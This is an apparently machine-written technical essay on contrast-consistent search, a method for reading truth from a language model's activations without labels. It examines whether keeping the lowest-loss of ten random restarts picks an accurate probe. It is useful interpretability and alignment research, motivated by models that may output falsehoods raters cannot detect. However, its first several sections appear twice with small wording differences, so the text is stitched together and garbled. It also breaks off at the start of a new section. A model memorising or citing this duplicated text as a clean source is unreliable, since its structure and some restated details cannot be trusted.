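# Choosing among random restarts of contrast-consistent search by lowest unsupervised loss

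## How contrast-consistent search is trained and how one run is kept

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) gets yes-or-no answers from a language model by examining the model's internal activity instead of the text it writes. It needs no examples labelled with correct answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They were concerned that a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat human misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may produce falsehoods the raters can't catch. If such a model still represents internally whether a statement is true, a method that reads that representation directly could avoid both problems.

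Contrast-consistent search trains a very small classifier from random starting values. Different starting values can lead to different classifiers, so Burns and colleagues train ten and keep the one with the lowest value of the training objective, which they can compute without knowing any correct answers. Later work has copied this rule. Whether it picks a good classifier depends on what the objective measures.

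### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge, a model people often use to test CCS, has 48 layers, and each list has 1,536 entries, so it can be pictured as a point in a 1,536-dimensional space. By default, Burns and colleagues use the last layer's activations for the last token of the text.

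A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input while the language model itself stays fixed. The CCS probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and puts the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

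Here $\tilde\phi(x)$ is the normalized list of activations for the statement $x$, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is the constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the output is meant to be the probability that $x$ is true. If the statements were labelled, fitting $\theta$ would be ordinary logistic regression.

CCS trains on contrast pairs instead of labels. Each pair is one question written out with two different answers, such as "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. One text is true and the other is false, and CCS can use that fact without anyone marking which is which. Any two mutually exclusive answers will do. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues use "positive" and "negative".

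There is a catch, which is that the two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. A probe that gave nearly 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and nearly 0 to every text ending in "No" would look perfectly coherent, and it would answer "Yes" to every question. To block this, Burns and colleagues centre the two groups separately. They compute the mean $\mu^+$ of all the "Yes" activations and the mean $\mu^-$ of all the "No" activations, and subtract each from its own group:

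$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Subtracting the means leaves both groups with the same mean, and they no longer form two separate clusters. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, a step they consider less essential, and when they train on several wordings of the same task they normalize each wording separately. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) goes further by using a technique called LEACE to erase all linear information about which of the two words came last.

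### The loss and the prediction

The training objective, or loss, is a number that training tries to make small. For each question $q_i$ it has two parts. The consistency term rests on the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2$$

A probe could satisfy this by giving 0.5 to everything, which would be useless. The confidence term penalizes that by asking for the smaller of the two probabilities to be near zero:

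$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

This term wouldn't do on its own, since a probe could satisfy it by calling both statements false. The CCS loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all $n$ contrast pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}}(\theta, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L_{\text{consistency}} + L_{\text{confidence}}\big]$$

Once training is over, the probe offers two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", namely $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$. They need not agree exactly, so the prediction is their average:

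$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(x_i^+) + 1 - p(x_i^-)\big)$$

An average above 0.5 counts as one answer and an average below 0.5 as the other. The loss does not determine which side means "Yes", so in their evaluations Burns and colleagues use whichever labelling is more accurate on the test set.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has only two activations per token. For the cat question, the "Yes" text gives (3.0, 1.5) and the "No" text gives (−2.6, 0.4). Across all the questions, the "Yes" texts average (2.0, 1.0) and the "No" texts average (−2.0, 1.0), so the first activation mostly reflects the final word. Centring subtracts these averages, leaving (1.0, 0.5) for "Yes" and (−0.6, −0.6) for "No". A probe with weights (2, 1) and constant 0 then gives weighted sums of 2.5 and −1.8, which the sigmoid turns into probabilities of 0.924 for "Yes" and 0.142 for "No".

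The probe's two outputs add up to a little more than 1, so the consistency term is 0.004. The confidence term is 0.142 squared, or 0.020, and the question contributes about 0.024 to the loss. If the probe output 0.5 for both texts, the question would contribute 0.25. The averaged prediction is 0.89, which counts as "Yes" if high values mean "Yes". The calculation doesn't use a label for whether cats are mammals.

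### Ten runs, one kept

For each dataset, Burns and colleagues sample 1,000 examples (500 for one small dataset), train on 60% of them and test on the rest. Each question appears in about nine wordings, so a typical probe trains on roughly 5,400 contrast pairs. Their main text and appendix describe the procedure as follows.

1. Append a constant 1 to every normalized activation list. The constant $b$ then becomes one more weight, and $\theta$ has $d+1$ entries where the activations have $d$.
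2. Draw $\theta$ at random and scale it to length 1.
3. Minimize the CCS loss on the training pairs with AdamW, a standard optimizer that moves the weights downhill in small steps. Use a learning rate (step size) of 0.01 and 1,000 epochs, that is, passes through the training data.
4. Record the loss and the weights.
5. Go back to step 2 until there are ten runs.
6. Keep the run with the lowest loss and throw away the other nine.

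In symbols, if $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{10}$ are the ten sets of trained weights, the rule keeps

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{k} L_{\text{CCS}}(\theta_k)$$

The runs use the same data and settings and differ only in the random draw at step 2. Because the probe is small, training all ten takes little compute.

The paper's phrase "lowest unsupervised loss" could mean the loss at the end of training or the lowest value reached during it, and the loss could be computed on the training pairs or on held-out pairs. A code walkthrough titled *discovering latent knowledge without supervision*, much of which its writer took from the authors' public repository, settles both points, though only second-hand. The training function returns the last epoch's loss on the whole training set, and an outer loop keeps a copy of the probe whenever that loss is the lowest so far. Because the comparison uses no held-out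 set, a lower loss counts in a run's favor even when it comes from fitting accidents of the training pairs.

The settings in the walkthrough are close to the published ones. It uses ten tries, 1,000 epochs and a weight decay of 0.01 (a mild pull of all weights towards zero), but its learning rate is 0.001, a tenth of the value in the paper. It also starts each probe from the default initialization of the PyTorch programming library, whereas the paper uses a random vector of length 1. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, uses the same number of tries and epochs, weight decay and learning rate as the walkthrough, and also keeps the restart with the lowest CCS loss. These shared settings seem to come from the released code, though I don't know exactly how they were passed on.

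## How contrast-consistent search is trained and how one run is kept

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) gets yes-or-no answers from a language model's internal activity instead of the text it writes, and it needs no examples labelled with correct answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat human misconceptions, and a model trained to get high ratings from people may produce falsehoods the raters can't catch. If such a model still represents internally whether a statement is true, a method that reads that representation directly could avoid both problems.

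Contrast-consistent search trains a very small classifier to read a language model's activations, starting from random weights. Different starting weights can lead to different classifiers, so Burns and colleagues train ten and keep the one with the lowest training loss, which they can compute without knowing any correct answers. Later work has copied this rule. Whether it picks a good classifier depends on what the loss measures.

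### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge, one of the models people have tried CCS on, has 48 layers, and each list has 1,536 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a 1,536-dimensional space. By default, Burns and colleagues use the last token's activations from the last layer.

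A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input while the language model itself stays fixed. The CCS probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and puts the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

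Here $\tilde\phi(x)$ is the normalized list of activations for statement $x$, $\theta$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the output should represent the probability that $x$ is true. If the statements were labelled, fitting $\theta$ would be ordinary logistic regression.

CCS uses contrast pairs instead of labels. Each pair is a question, such as "Are cats mammals?", written out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts is true and the other is false, and the method can use that fact without anyone labeling which is which. Any two mutually exclusive answers will work, and for film reviews Burns and colleagues use "positive" and "negative".

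There is a catch, which is that the two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. A probe that gave nearly 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and nearly 0 to every text ending in "No" would look perfectly coherent, and it would answer "Yes" to every question. To block this, Burns and colleagues centre the two groups separately. They compute the mean $\mu^+$ of all the "Yes" activations and the mean $\mu^-$ of all the "No" activations, and subtract each from its own group:

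$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Afterwards both groups have the same mean and no longer form two separate clusters. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, though they consider this step less essential. When they train on several wordings of the same task, they normalize each wording separately. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) goes further than subtracting means by using LEACE, a technique that erases all linear information about which of the two words came last.

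### The loss and the prediction

The training objective, or loss, is a number that training tries to make small. For each question $q_i$ it has two parts. The consistency term rests on the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2$$

A probe could satisfy this by giving 0.5 to everything, which would be useless. The confidence term penalizes that by asking for the smaller of the two probabilities to be near zero:

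$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

This term wouldn't do on its own, since a probe could satisfy it by calling both statements false. The CCS loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all $n$ contrast pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}}(\theta, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L_{\text{consistency}} + L_{\text{confidence}}\big]$$

Once training is over, the probe offers two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", namely $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$. They need not agree exactly, so the prediction is their average:

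$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(x_i^+) + 1 - p(x_i^-)\big)$$

An average above 0.5 counts as one answer and an average below 0.5 as the other. The loss does not determine which side means "Yes", so in their evaluations Burns and colleagues use whichever labelling gives the higher accuracy on the test set.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has only two activations per token, and that the cat question gives (3.0, 1.5) for the "Yes" text and (−2.6, 0.4) for the "No" text. Across all the questions, the "Yes" texts average (2.0, 1.0) and the "No" texts average (−2.0, 1.0), so the first activation mostly reflects the final word. Centring subtracts these averages, leaving (1.0, 0.5) for the "Yes" text and (−0.6, −0.6) for the "No" text. A probe with weights (2, 1) and constant 0 then gives weighted sums of 2.5 and −1.8, which the sigmoid turns into probabilities of 0.924 for the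 "Yes" text and 0.142 for the "No" text.

These two probabilities add up to a little more than 1, so the consistency term is 0.004. The confidence term is 0.142 squared, or 0.020, so the question contributes about 0.024 to the loss. If the probe gave 0.5 for both texts, the question would contribute 0.25. The averaged prediction is 0.89, which means "Yes" if high values stand for "Yes". The calculation does not use the fact that cats are mammals.

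### Ten runs, one kept

Burns and colleagues sample 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from one small dataset), train on 60% of them and test on the rest. Each example appears in about nine wordings, so a typical probe trains on about 5,400 contrast pairs.

1. Append a constant 1 to every normalized activation list. The constant $b$ then becomes one more weight, and $\theta$ has $d+1$ entries where the activations have $d$.
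2. Draw $\theta$ at random and scale it to length 1.
3. Minimize the CCS loss on the training pairs with AdamW, a standard optimizer that moves the weights downhill in small steps. Use a learning rate (step size) of 0.01 and 1,000 epochs, that is, passes through the training data.
4. Record the loss and the weights.
5. Go back to step 2 until there are ten runs.
6. Keep the run with the lowest loss and throw away the other nine.

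In symbols, if $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{10}$ are the ten sets of trained weights, the rule keeps

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta_k} L_{\text{CCS}}(\theta_k)$$

The ten runs use the same data and settings and differ only in the random draw at step 2. Because the probe is small, training all of them takes little compute.

The paper's phrase "lowest unsupervised loss" doesn't specify whether the loss is the final value or the lowest reached during training, or whether it is computed on the training pairs or on held-out pairs. A code walkthrough titled *discovering latent knowledge without supervision*, much of which its writer took from the authors' public repository, gives second-hand evidence on both points. Its training function returns the loss from the last epoch, computed on the whole training set, and an outer loop keeps a copy of the probe whenever that loss is the lowest so far. The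 comparison uses no held-out set, so a lower loss counts in a run's favor even if it comes from fitting chance features of the training pairs.

The walkthrough's settings are close to the published ones. It uses ten tries, 1,000 epochs and a weight decay of 0.01 (a mild pull of all weights towards zero). But its learning rate is 0.001, a tenth of the paper's value, and it starts each probe from the default initialization of the PyTorch library, while the paper starts from a random vector of length 1. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations by language models, uses the same four numbers and also keeps the restart with the lowest CCS loss. The settings in both seem to come from the released code, though the match could be a coincidence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which uses CCS as a baseline, takes its hyperparameters from the original paper,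 so two papers can both run "standard" CCS with learning rates that differ tenfold.

The released code also had bugs, some of which affect the selection rule. An unsigned list, *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, includes a missing sigmoid in the linear probe, an indentation error in the training loop (since fixed) and a faulty line where the code initializes the probe. Without the sigmoid, the outputs can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and anyone ranking runs by loss is no longer using the published loss. Another listed problem is that the code did not normalize the variance of the activations by default, which matters a lot with even slight regularization. Weight decay, for example, makes it harder for a probe on small activations to reach confident outputs, because it holds down the large weights the probe needs.

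These entries concern the GitHub repository. The list has separate entries for a zip file of code, and they do not include the missing sigmoid, so the list gives no reason to think that it lowered the published accuracies. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner option for anyone starting today, a package that contains both the original method and a version with a faster optimizer.

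### Why one run is not enough

A convex function is shaped like a bowl, and a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the same bottom. Logistic regression with labels has a convex loss, so it doesn't need random restarts. The CCS loss is not convex, as the cat question shows. The probe with weights (2, 1) had a loss of 0.024 on that question. Flipping the signs of both weights, to (−2, −1), changes the probabilities to 0.076 and 0.858 and the loss to 0.010. The probe halfway between these two has both weights at zero, gives 0.5 to everything, and has a loss of 0.25. If the loss were convex, the halfway probe's loss could not exceed the average of the other two, but it is more than ten times that average.

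So there are at least two valleys with a ridge between them, and an optimizer that only goes downhill ends up in the valley it started above. With thousands of questions and over a thousand weights, there may be many more valleys.

A probe's random starting weights can affect the result through the confidence term, which acts only on the smaller of the two probabilities in a pair. Suppose a random probe gives 0.52 to the "Yes" text and 0.48 to the "No" text. The confidence term then pushes the 0.48 down, and the pair drifts further towards "Yes". If the starting probabilities were reversed, the pair would drift towards "No". All the pairs share one set of weights, so their effects compete and no single pair decides the outcome, but their chance initial leanings help determine the probe's final direction.

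This shows that runs can end up in different places, not that they do or that the differences matter for accuracy. The *Quirky Language Models* paper gives the same reason for restarting, calls keeping the lowest-loss run "best practice", and uses ten restarts, like Burns and colleagues. It replaces Adam with L-BFGS, an optimizer that converges faster. In initial experiments, the change made no significant difference to how well the probe ranked true statements above false ones. A better optimizer reaches a minimum sooner but still needs a starting point. Removing the random start requires a different formulation, such as the closed-form version in Schouten and Bloem's *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025).

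### Other choices made by the loss

Burns and colleagues use the unsupervised loss for more than choosing among restarts. They say they chose a learning rate of 0.01 because it was good for consistently reaching a low loss. Three of their six models, T5, UnifiedQA and T0, have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. To choose which activations to read in these models, they train CCS on the last layer of both the encoder and the decoder and use whichever "generally achieves a lower unsupervised loss". That is the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA, and the decoder for T0.

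The paper reports accuracy for both the encoder and the decoder of UnifiedQA, so the choice between them by loss can be checked. The encoder had the lower loss and the higher accuracy, 82.1% compared with 81.0% for the decoder. This is weak evidence for choosing among restarts by loss, because it is a single case and compares two sets of activations rather than restarts on the same set.

The same keep-the-lowest rule turns up in a sister method in the same paper, bimodal salience search. It starts from the difference between the two centred activations in each pair, $c_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$, and looks for a direction along which these differences fall into two tight clumps, one on each side of zero. Its loss is the variance inside the clumps divided by the variance overall:

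$$L(\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i \mid \theta^\top c_i < 0\} + \operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i \mid \theta^\top c_i \ge 0\}}{\operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i\}}$$

This objective can also have several local minima. Burns and colleagues minimize it from 20 random starting directions, for 20 epochs each, and keep the direction with the lowest loss. They compare this method with a simpler, related one that has no random start and takes the top principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most.

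### The published accuracy and what is missing from it

The table gives the main results from Burns and colleagues, averaged over ten datasets and five models. They leave T0 out of the averages because its training included nine of the ten datasets. "Zero-shot" means asking the model the question and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. The calibrated version shifts the threshold so that the two answers come up equally often. The last row is a probe trained with the correct labels, which Burns and colleagues treat as a ceiling.

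| Method | Random starts | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | none | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 10, lowest loss kept | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Top principal component | none | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Bimodal salience search | 20, lowest loss kept | 70.2% | 3.7 |
| Logistic regression with labels | none | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS beats calibrated zero-shot by four points on average, but on RoBERTa it does worse, at 62.1% against 64.3%. It beats the top principal component by only about one point, so ten random starts and a non-convex objective improved accuracy rather little over a method that uses neither.

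The last column shows how much accuracy varies from one wording of the questions to another. Burns and colleagues measure this deviation for each model and dataset, then average the deviations. They don't use the nine discarded runs, so the column doesn't show the spread among restarts. Their other measures of variation don't involve restarts either. The standard error of at most 0.8 points in their appendix reflects the finite number of test questions (3,800 in all), and in an experiment with very small training sets they redraw the training pairs 32 times and average the results.

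The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the individual restarts or compare loss with accuracy across them. The selection gain, which is the accuracy of the kept run minus the average accuracy of all ten, therefore can't be calculated. Choosing the run with the lowest loss could have added several points to the 71.2%, made no difference, or even given a lower accuracy than a random pick among the ten. The labelled probe reached 83.7%, which shows that the activations held a good deal more usable information than the kept runs extracted, but the paper doesn't report whether any of the discarded runs came closer to that figure.

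## What a low or high loss says about a single run

A CCS run can fail in four ways. A degenerate run gives nearly the same output for every statement, so its outputs carry almost no information. An overfitted run gives coherent outputs on its training pairs but not on new ones. A wrong-feature run gives confident, consistent outputs on new pairs, but it sorts them by something other than truth. A sign-reversed run separates true statements from false ones but swaps the labels, so it classifies "cats are mammals" as false.

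The training loss is enough to detect a degenerate run, but detecting an overfitted one requires the loss on pairs held out from training. Neither loss can be used to detect a wrong feature or a reversed sign, because neither is calculated from the correct answers.

### Reference values

With $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probe's outputs on the "Yes" and "No" texts, the CCS loss of one question is

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

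and lies between 0 and 2. The table works it out for a few pairs of outputs.

| $(p^+, p^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.95, "Yes" |
| (0.05, 0.95) | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.05, "No" |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5, undecided |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5, undecided |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.5, undecided |
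| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5, undecided |
| (0.95, 0.90) | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.53 | 0.525, "Yes" |

A probe that outputs a constant $k$ has loss $(2k-1)^2 + k^2$, which is lowest at $k = 0.4$, where it equals 0.20, compared with 0.25 at $k = 0.5$. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) uses 0.20 as the baseline a trained probe should beat. If one of ten restarts gets well below 0.20 on the training pairs, the lowest-loss rule won't select a constant probe.

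The reverse inference is less safe. An average loss of 0.20 could come from a constant probe, which is useless, or from one that gives (0.95, 0.05) on 87% of the pairs and (0.95, 0.90) on the other 13%, which could be very accurate. A histogram of the outputs would distinguish the two probes.

Outputs close to 0.5 aren't proof of a degenerate run either. The pair (0.51, 0.49) has a loss of 0.24 but gives the same answer as (0.95, 0.05). According to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) modified the CCS objective and got better accuracy even though its probes' outputs clustered around 0.5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that CCS outputs are really probabilities.

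Suppose a low-loss probe for film reviews responds to whether the review names an actor. It gives (0.95, 0.05) when there is a name and (0.05, 0.95) when there isn't. Every review then has a loss of 0.0025, the same as for an equally confident probe that tracked whether the review was positive. If naming an actor has nothing to do with liking the film, the probe's answers are right about half the time. Measuring the loss on held-out reviews wouldn't reveal the problem, since the probe would be just as confident and consistent on those. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions could in principle reach a loss this low.

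### Why a high loss can go with a right answer

In the last row of the table, the probe gives both texts a probability close to 1 of being true, and its loss is six times that of a coin-flipping probe. It still answers "Yes" because the averaged prediction is above 0.5 whenever $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$, however small the gap. Accuracy therefore depends only on which of the two outputs is larger, while the loss depends heavily on their sum.

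The sigmoid is increasing, so $p^+ > p^-$ exactly when $\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x^+) > \theta^\top\tilde\phi(x^-)$. This comparison does not depend on the constant $b$ or the magnitude of $\theta$. Two runs that differ only in these therefore give identical answers to every question, even though their losses can be far apart.

The cat question from the previous section shows how much the size of the weights can affect the loss. With weights (2, 1), its loss was 0.024. Doubling the weights to (4, 2) moves the probabilities to 0.993 and 0.027 and cuts the loss to 0.001, about a twentieth of what it was, without changing any answers. On an inconsistent pair, doubling the weights raises the loss. If the weighted sums are 1.0 and 0.8, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69 and the loss is 0.65. With doubled weights the loss is 1.20, but the answer is still "Yes". So part of any difference in loss between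 two runs may only reflect the size of their weights.

### The downward bias and its correction

The outputs (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1) contradict themselves equally badly. One pair makes both answers true and the other makes both false. But their losses are 1.45 and 0.65, because the confidence term looks only for an output near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues call this a quirk of the formulation and see no reason to want it. They replace the confidence term with a symmetric one:

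$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-),\, 1 - p(x_i^+),\, 1 - p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

Now (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1) both have a loss of 0.65. The best constant outputs are 0.4 and 0.6, each with a loss of 0.20.

The original and symmetric losses are equal whenever $p^+$ and $p^-$ add up to 1 or less, so the correction hardly matters for a consistent probe. For an inconsistent one, it can change which run has the lower loss. For example, if one run gives $(p^+, p^-) = (0.8, 0.6)$ and another gives $(0.3, 0.2)$, both answer "Yes". The original loss is 0.52 for the first run and 0.29 for the second, so the second is lower. The symmetric loss is 0.20 for the first and still 0.29 for the second, so the first is lower.

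The original loss also treats a probe and its mirror image differently. In the previous section, reversing both weights of the cat probe lowered its loss from 0.024 to 0.010. The loss fell because the two outputs happened to add up to slightly more than 1 before the reversal and slightly less after it, so the drop isn't evidence about which sign is right. With the symmetric term, both probes have a loss of 0.010. Farquhar and colleagues use the symmetric loss in all their experiments, but they report all 50 random starts instead of keeping the one with the lowest loss, so the correction affects training but not selection.

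### Overfitting, and which pairs the loss comes from

Burns and colleagues didn't report the CCS loss on test data. Roger measured it, using a corrected copy of their code, ten random starts, and two of their models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He kept only the datasets on which a labelled probe reaches at least 90% accuracy, so the information was there to find. The test loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is higher than the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every input, but accuracy on the same test data stayed high.

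He attributes this to the probe badly overfitting its training pairs and becoming overconfident. On new questions it often gives both texts a high probability or both a low one, but the correct text usually still gets the higher of the two, so $p^+$ and $p^-$ are in the right order. This is the (0.95, 0.90) case from the table, repeated over many questions.

A histogram in the original paper hid the problem. It shows the averaged predictions of a UnifiedQA probe on COPA, a small dataset about causes and effects, but Burns and colleagues drew it from the training pairs without saying so. When Roger redrew it for test pairs, a bump appeared around 0.5, the average when a probe accepts or rejects both texts in a pair. A UnifiedQA probe can easily overfit COPA because it has more than a thousand weights and the dataset has only 300 training questions, each in about ten wordings.

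Roger trained his probes with the default weight decay of 0.01. When he removed it, the test loss got much worse and accuracy fell somewhat. That fits the arithmetic above, since weight decay keeps the weights small, and larger weights greatly increase the loss on an inconsistent pair without changing its answer. He recommends more data or more regularization than the original paper used. Farquhar and colleagues set weight decay to zero, so their probes may well have been overconfident on new pairs too, though they worked mostly with other models.

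The lowest-loss rule ranks restarts by training loss, which is less informative than held-out loss. Ranking by held-out loss would also need no labels, and it would penalize runs whose coherence doesn't carry over to new questions.

The held-out set should consist of whole questions, because a reworded training question is hardly new. The normalization means should come from the training pairs alone, but *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* reports that the released code normalizes the data before splitting it.

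In a comment on Roger's post, Burns said he didn't think the distinction between training and test data mattered much. CCS needs no labels, so anyone who wants answers to a set of hard questions can train on those questions. He regards the method as a form of clustering and cares mostly about whether the clusters are accurate. Another commenter replied that most papers on unsupervised learning do have a test set, and that the gap Roger found shows why.

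I think Burns is right that including the hard questions is legitimate, but that doesn't make training loss a good way to choose among runs. The optimizer has made the probe coherent on those same questions, so its coherence there is weak evidence of anything. Held-out loss also has a weakness, since a strict cut-off at 0.20 would have rejected some of Roger's probes, which had high accuracy.

### One bit from the labels

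The accuracies in this literature are not quite label-free, because Burns and colleagues use the test labels to decide which of the probe's two classes means "Yes". A probe that gets 5% of the answers right before this step therefore scores 95% after it. Farquhar and colleagues do the same and call the step "truth-disambiguation". It uses one bit of information from each test set's labels.

The scorer's choice of sign is only one bit, but it changes what counts as a poor score. Accuracy can no longer fall below 50%, and pure guessing on 400 test questions would average about 52%, because the scorer reverses the answers whenever fewer than half are right. Since the scorer can choose a different sign for each test set, a probe that was right on film reviews and exactly reversed on news topics would score high on both.

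Roger tested how much this scoring, which uses the labels to choose each probe's sign, raises accuracy by applying it to the random starting weights of CCS probes, without any training. They averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. Without the choice of sign, the average would have been 50%, because any random direction is as likely as its opposite. So on those datasets, one bit from the labels added 25 percentage points. It added that much only because true and false statements already lie far apart in the activations, so a random direction tends to separate them to some degree, though it may label them backwards.

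Roger concludes that researchers should compare CCS with random probes instead of 50% accuracy. He also finds that trained CCS probes do better than lucky random ones would. Burns agrees about the baseline but not about the size of the advantage. He reads Roger's plot as showing an improvement from 75% to 95%, which removes four-fifths of the errors. He also doubts that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, since UnifiedQA's training on question answering probably makes truth stand out unusually clearly.

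The post *CCS on compound sentences* reports figures for two newer models, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It tests probes on single answers and on pairs of answers joined by "and" or "or". In the table, the CCS probes were trained only on single answers, while logistic regression was trained with labels on the same kind of statement it was tested on.

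| Model | Test statements | Random probe | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | single | 60.2% | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | joined by "and" | 58.4% | 74.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | joined by "or" | 56.4% | 63.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | single | 65.4% | 75.9% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | joined by "and" | 57.3% | 75.0% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | joined by "or" | 55.1% | 61.0% | 96.9% |

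Burns's doubt looks reasonable here, as the random probes score well below 75%. The random probes still matter for interpreting the results, because CCS scores 75.9% on single answers with both models, but training gained about 16 points over a random probe on Llama 2 and only about 10 on Llama 3.

### Fixing the sign with "and" and "or"

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose a way to set the sign without labels. The method uses two statements that the probe puts in different groups, such as "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237". If the groups correspond to truth, one statement is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. This holds regardless of which statement is true, so the group the probe assigns to the "and" sentence is the false group.

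They say this works in principle, provided the language model can handle conjunctions. The probe also has to work on joined sentences after training only on single ones, and its groups have to correspond to truth. With the probe that responds to actors' names, joining a review that names an actor to one that doesn't would produce a text that names an actor, whether the joining word is "and" or "or". Both joined texts would land in the same group, which would at least be a warning. A subtler wrong feature could pass the test. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature representing another person's beliefs would satisfy the logical rules just as well as the model's own knowledge.

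The Llama results bear on the first two conditions. Logistic regression gets about 97% on joined statements, so both models represent whether a conjunction is true. CCS probes trained on single answers reach about 75% on "and" sentences, which is encouraging, but the scoring makes this weaker evidence. Random probes average well above 50% in the same table, so the author must have picked the better sign after seeing the accuracy, apparently for each test. A probe could therefore score 75% on "and" sentences using the opposite sign from the one that works on single answers, in which case the proposed fix would choose the wrong sign.

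The "or" sentences do much worse, and the post's author suspects confusion over whether "A or B" allows both to be true. That confusion wouldn't affect the sign test, because exactly one of the two statements is true there, so both readings of "or" give the same answer.

In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) used conjunctive logic to choose the probe's sign and report that this made CCS "fully unsupervised". Their abstract is evidence that this can be done, but it gives no figure for how often the conjunctions picked the right sign, so it is not much evidence of how reliable the method is. The method hasn't become standard. Fry and colleagues, writing later the same year, mention it but still score their probes with the dataset's labels.

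A handful of labels could also be used to choose the probe's sign. Suppose a probe separates true from false with 71% accuracy, the average that Burns and colleagues report. One question with a known answer then gives the right sign 71% of the time, and a majority vote over eleven independent questions gives it about 93% of the time. The labeled questions can be easy, as long as the probe has the same sign on them as on the hard questions that nobody can label.

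## How much restarts differ in accuracy and direction

The lowest-loss rule can only matter where restarts differ. If all ten runs score 94%, the rule returns a 94% probe whichever run it keeps. With $a_1, \dots, a_K$ as the truth accuracies of $K$ restarts and $\bar a$ as their mean, the selection gain has to fall in this range:

$$\min_k a_k - \bar a \;\le\; \text{selection gain} \;\le\; \max_k a_k - \bar a$$

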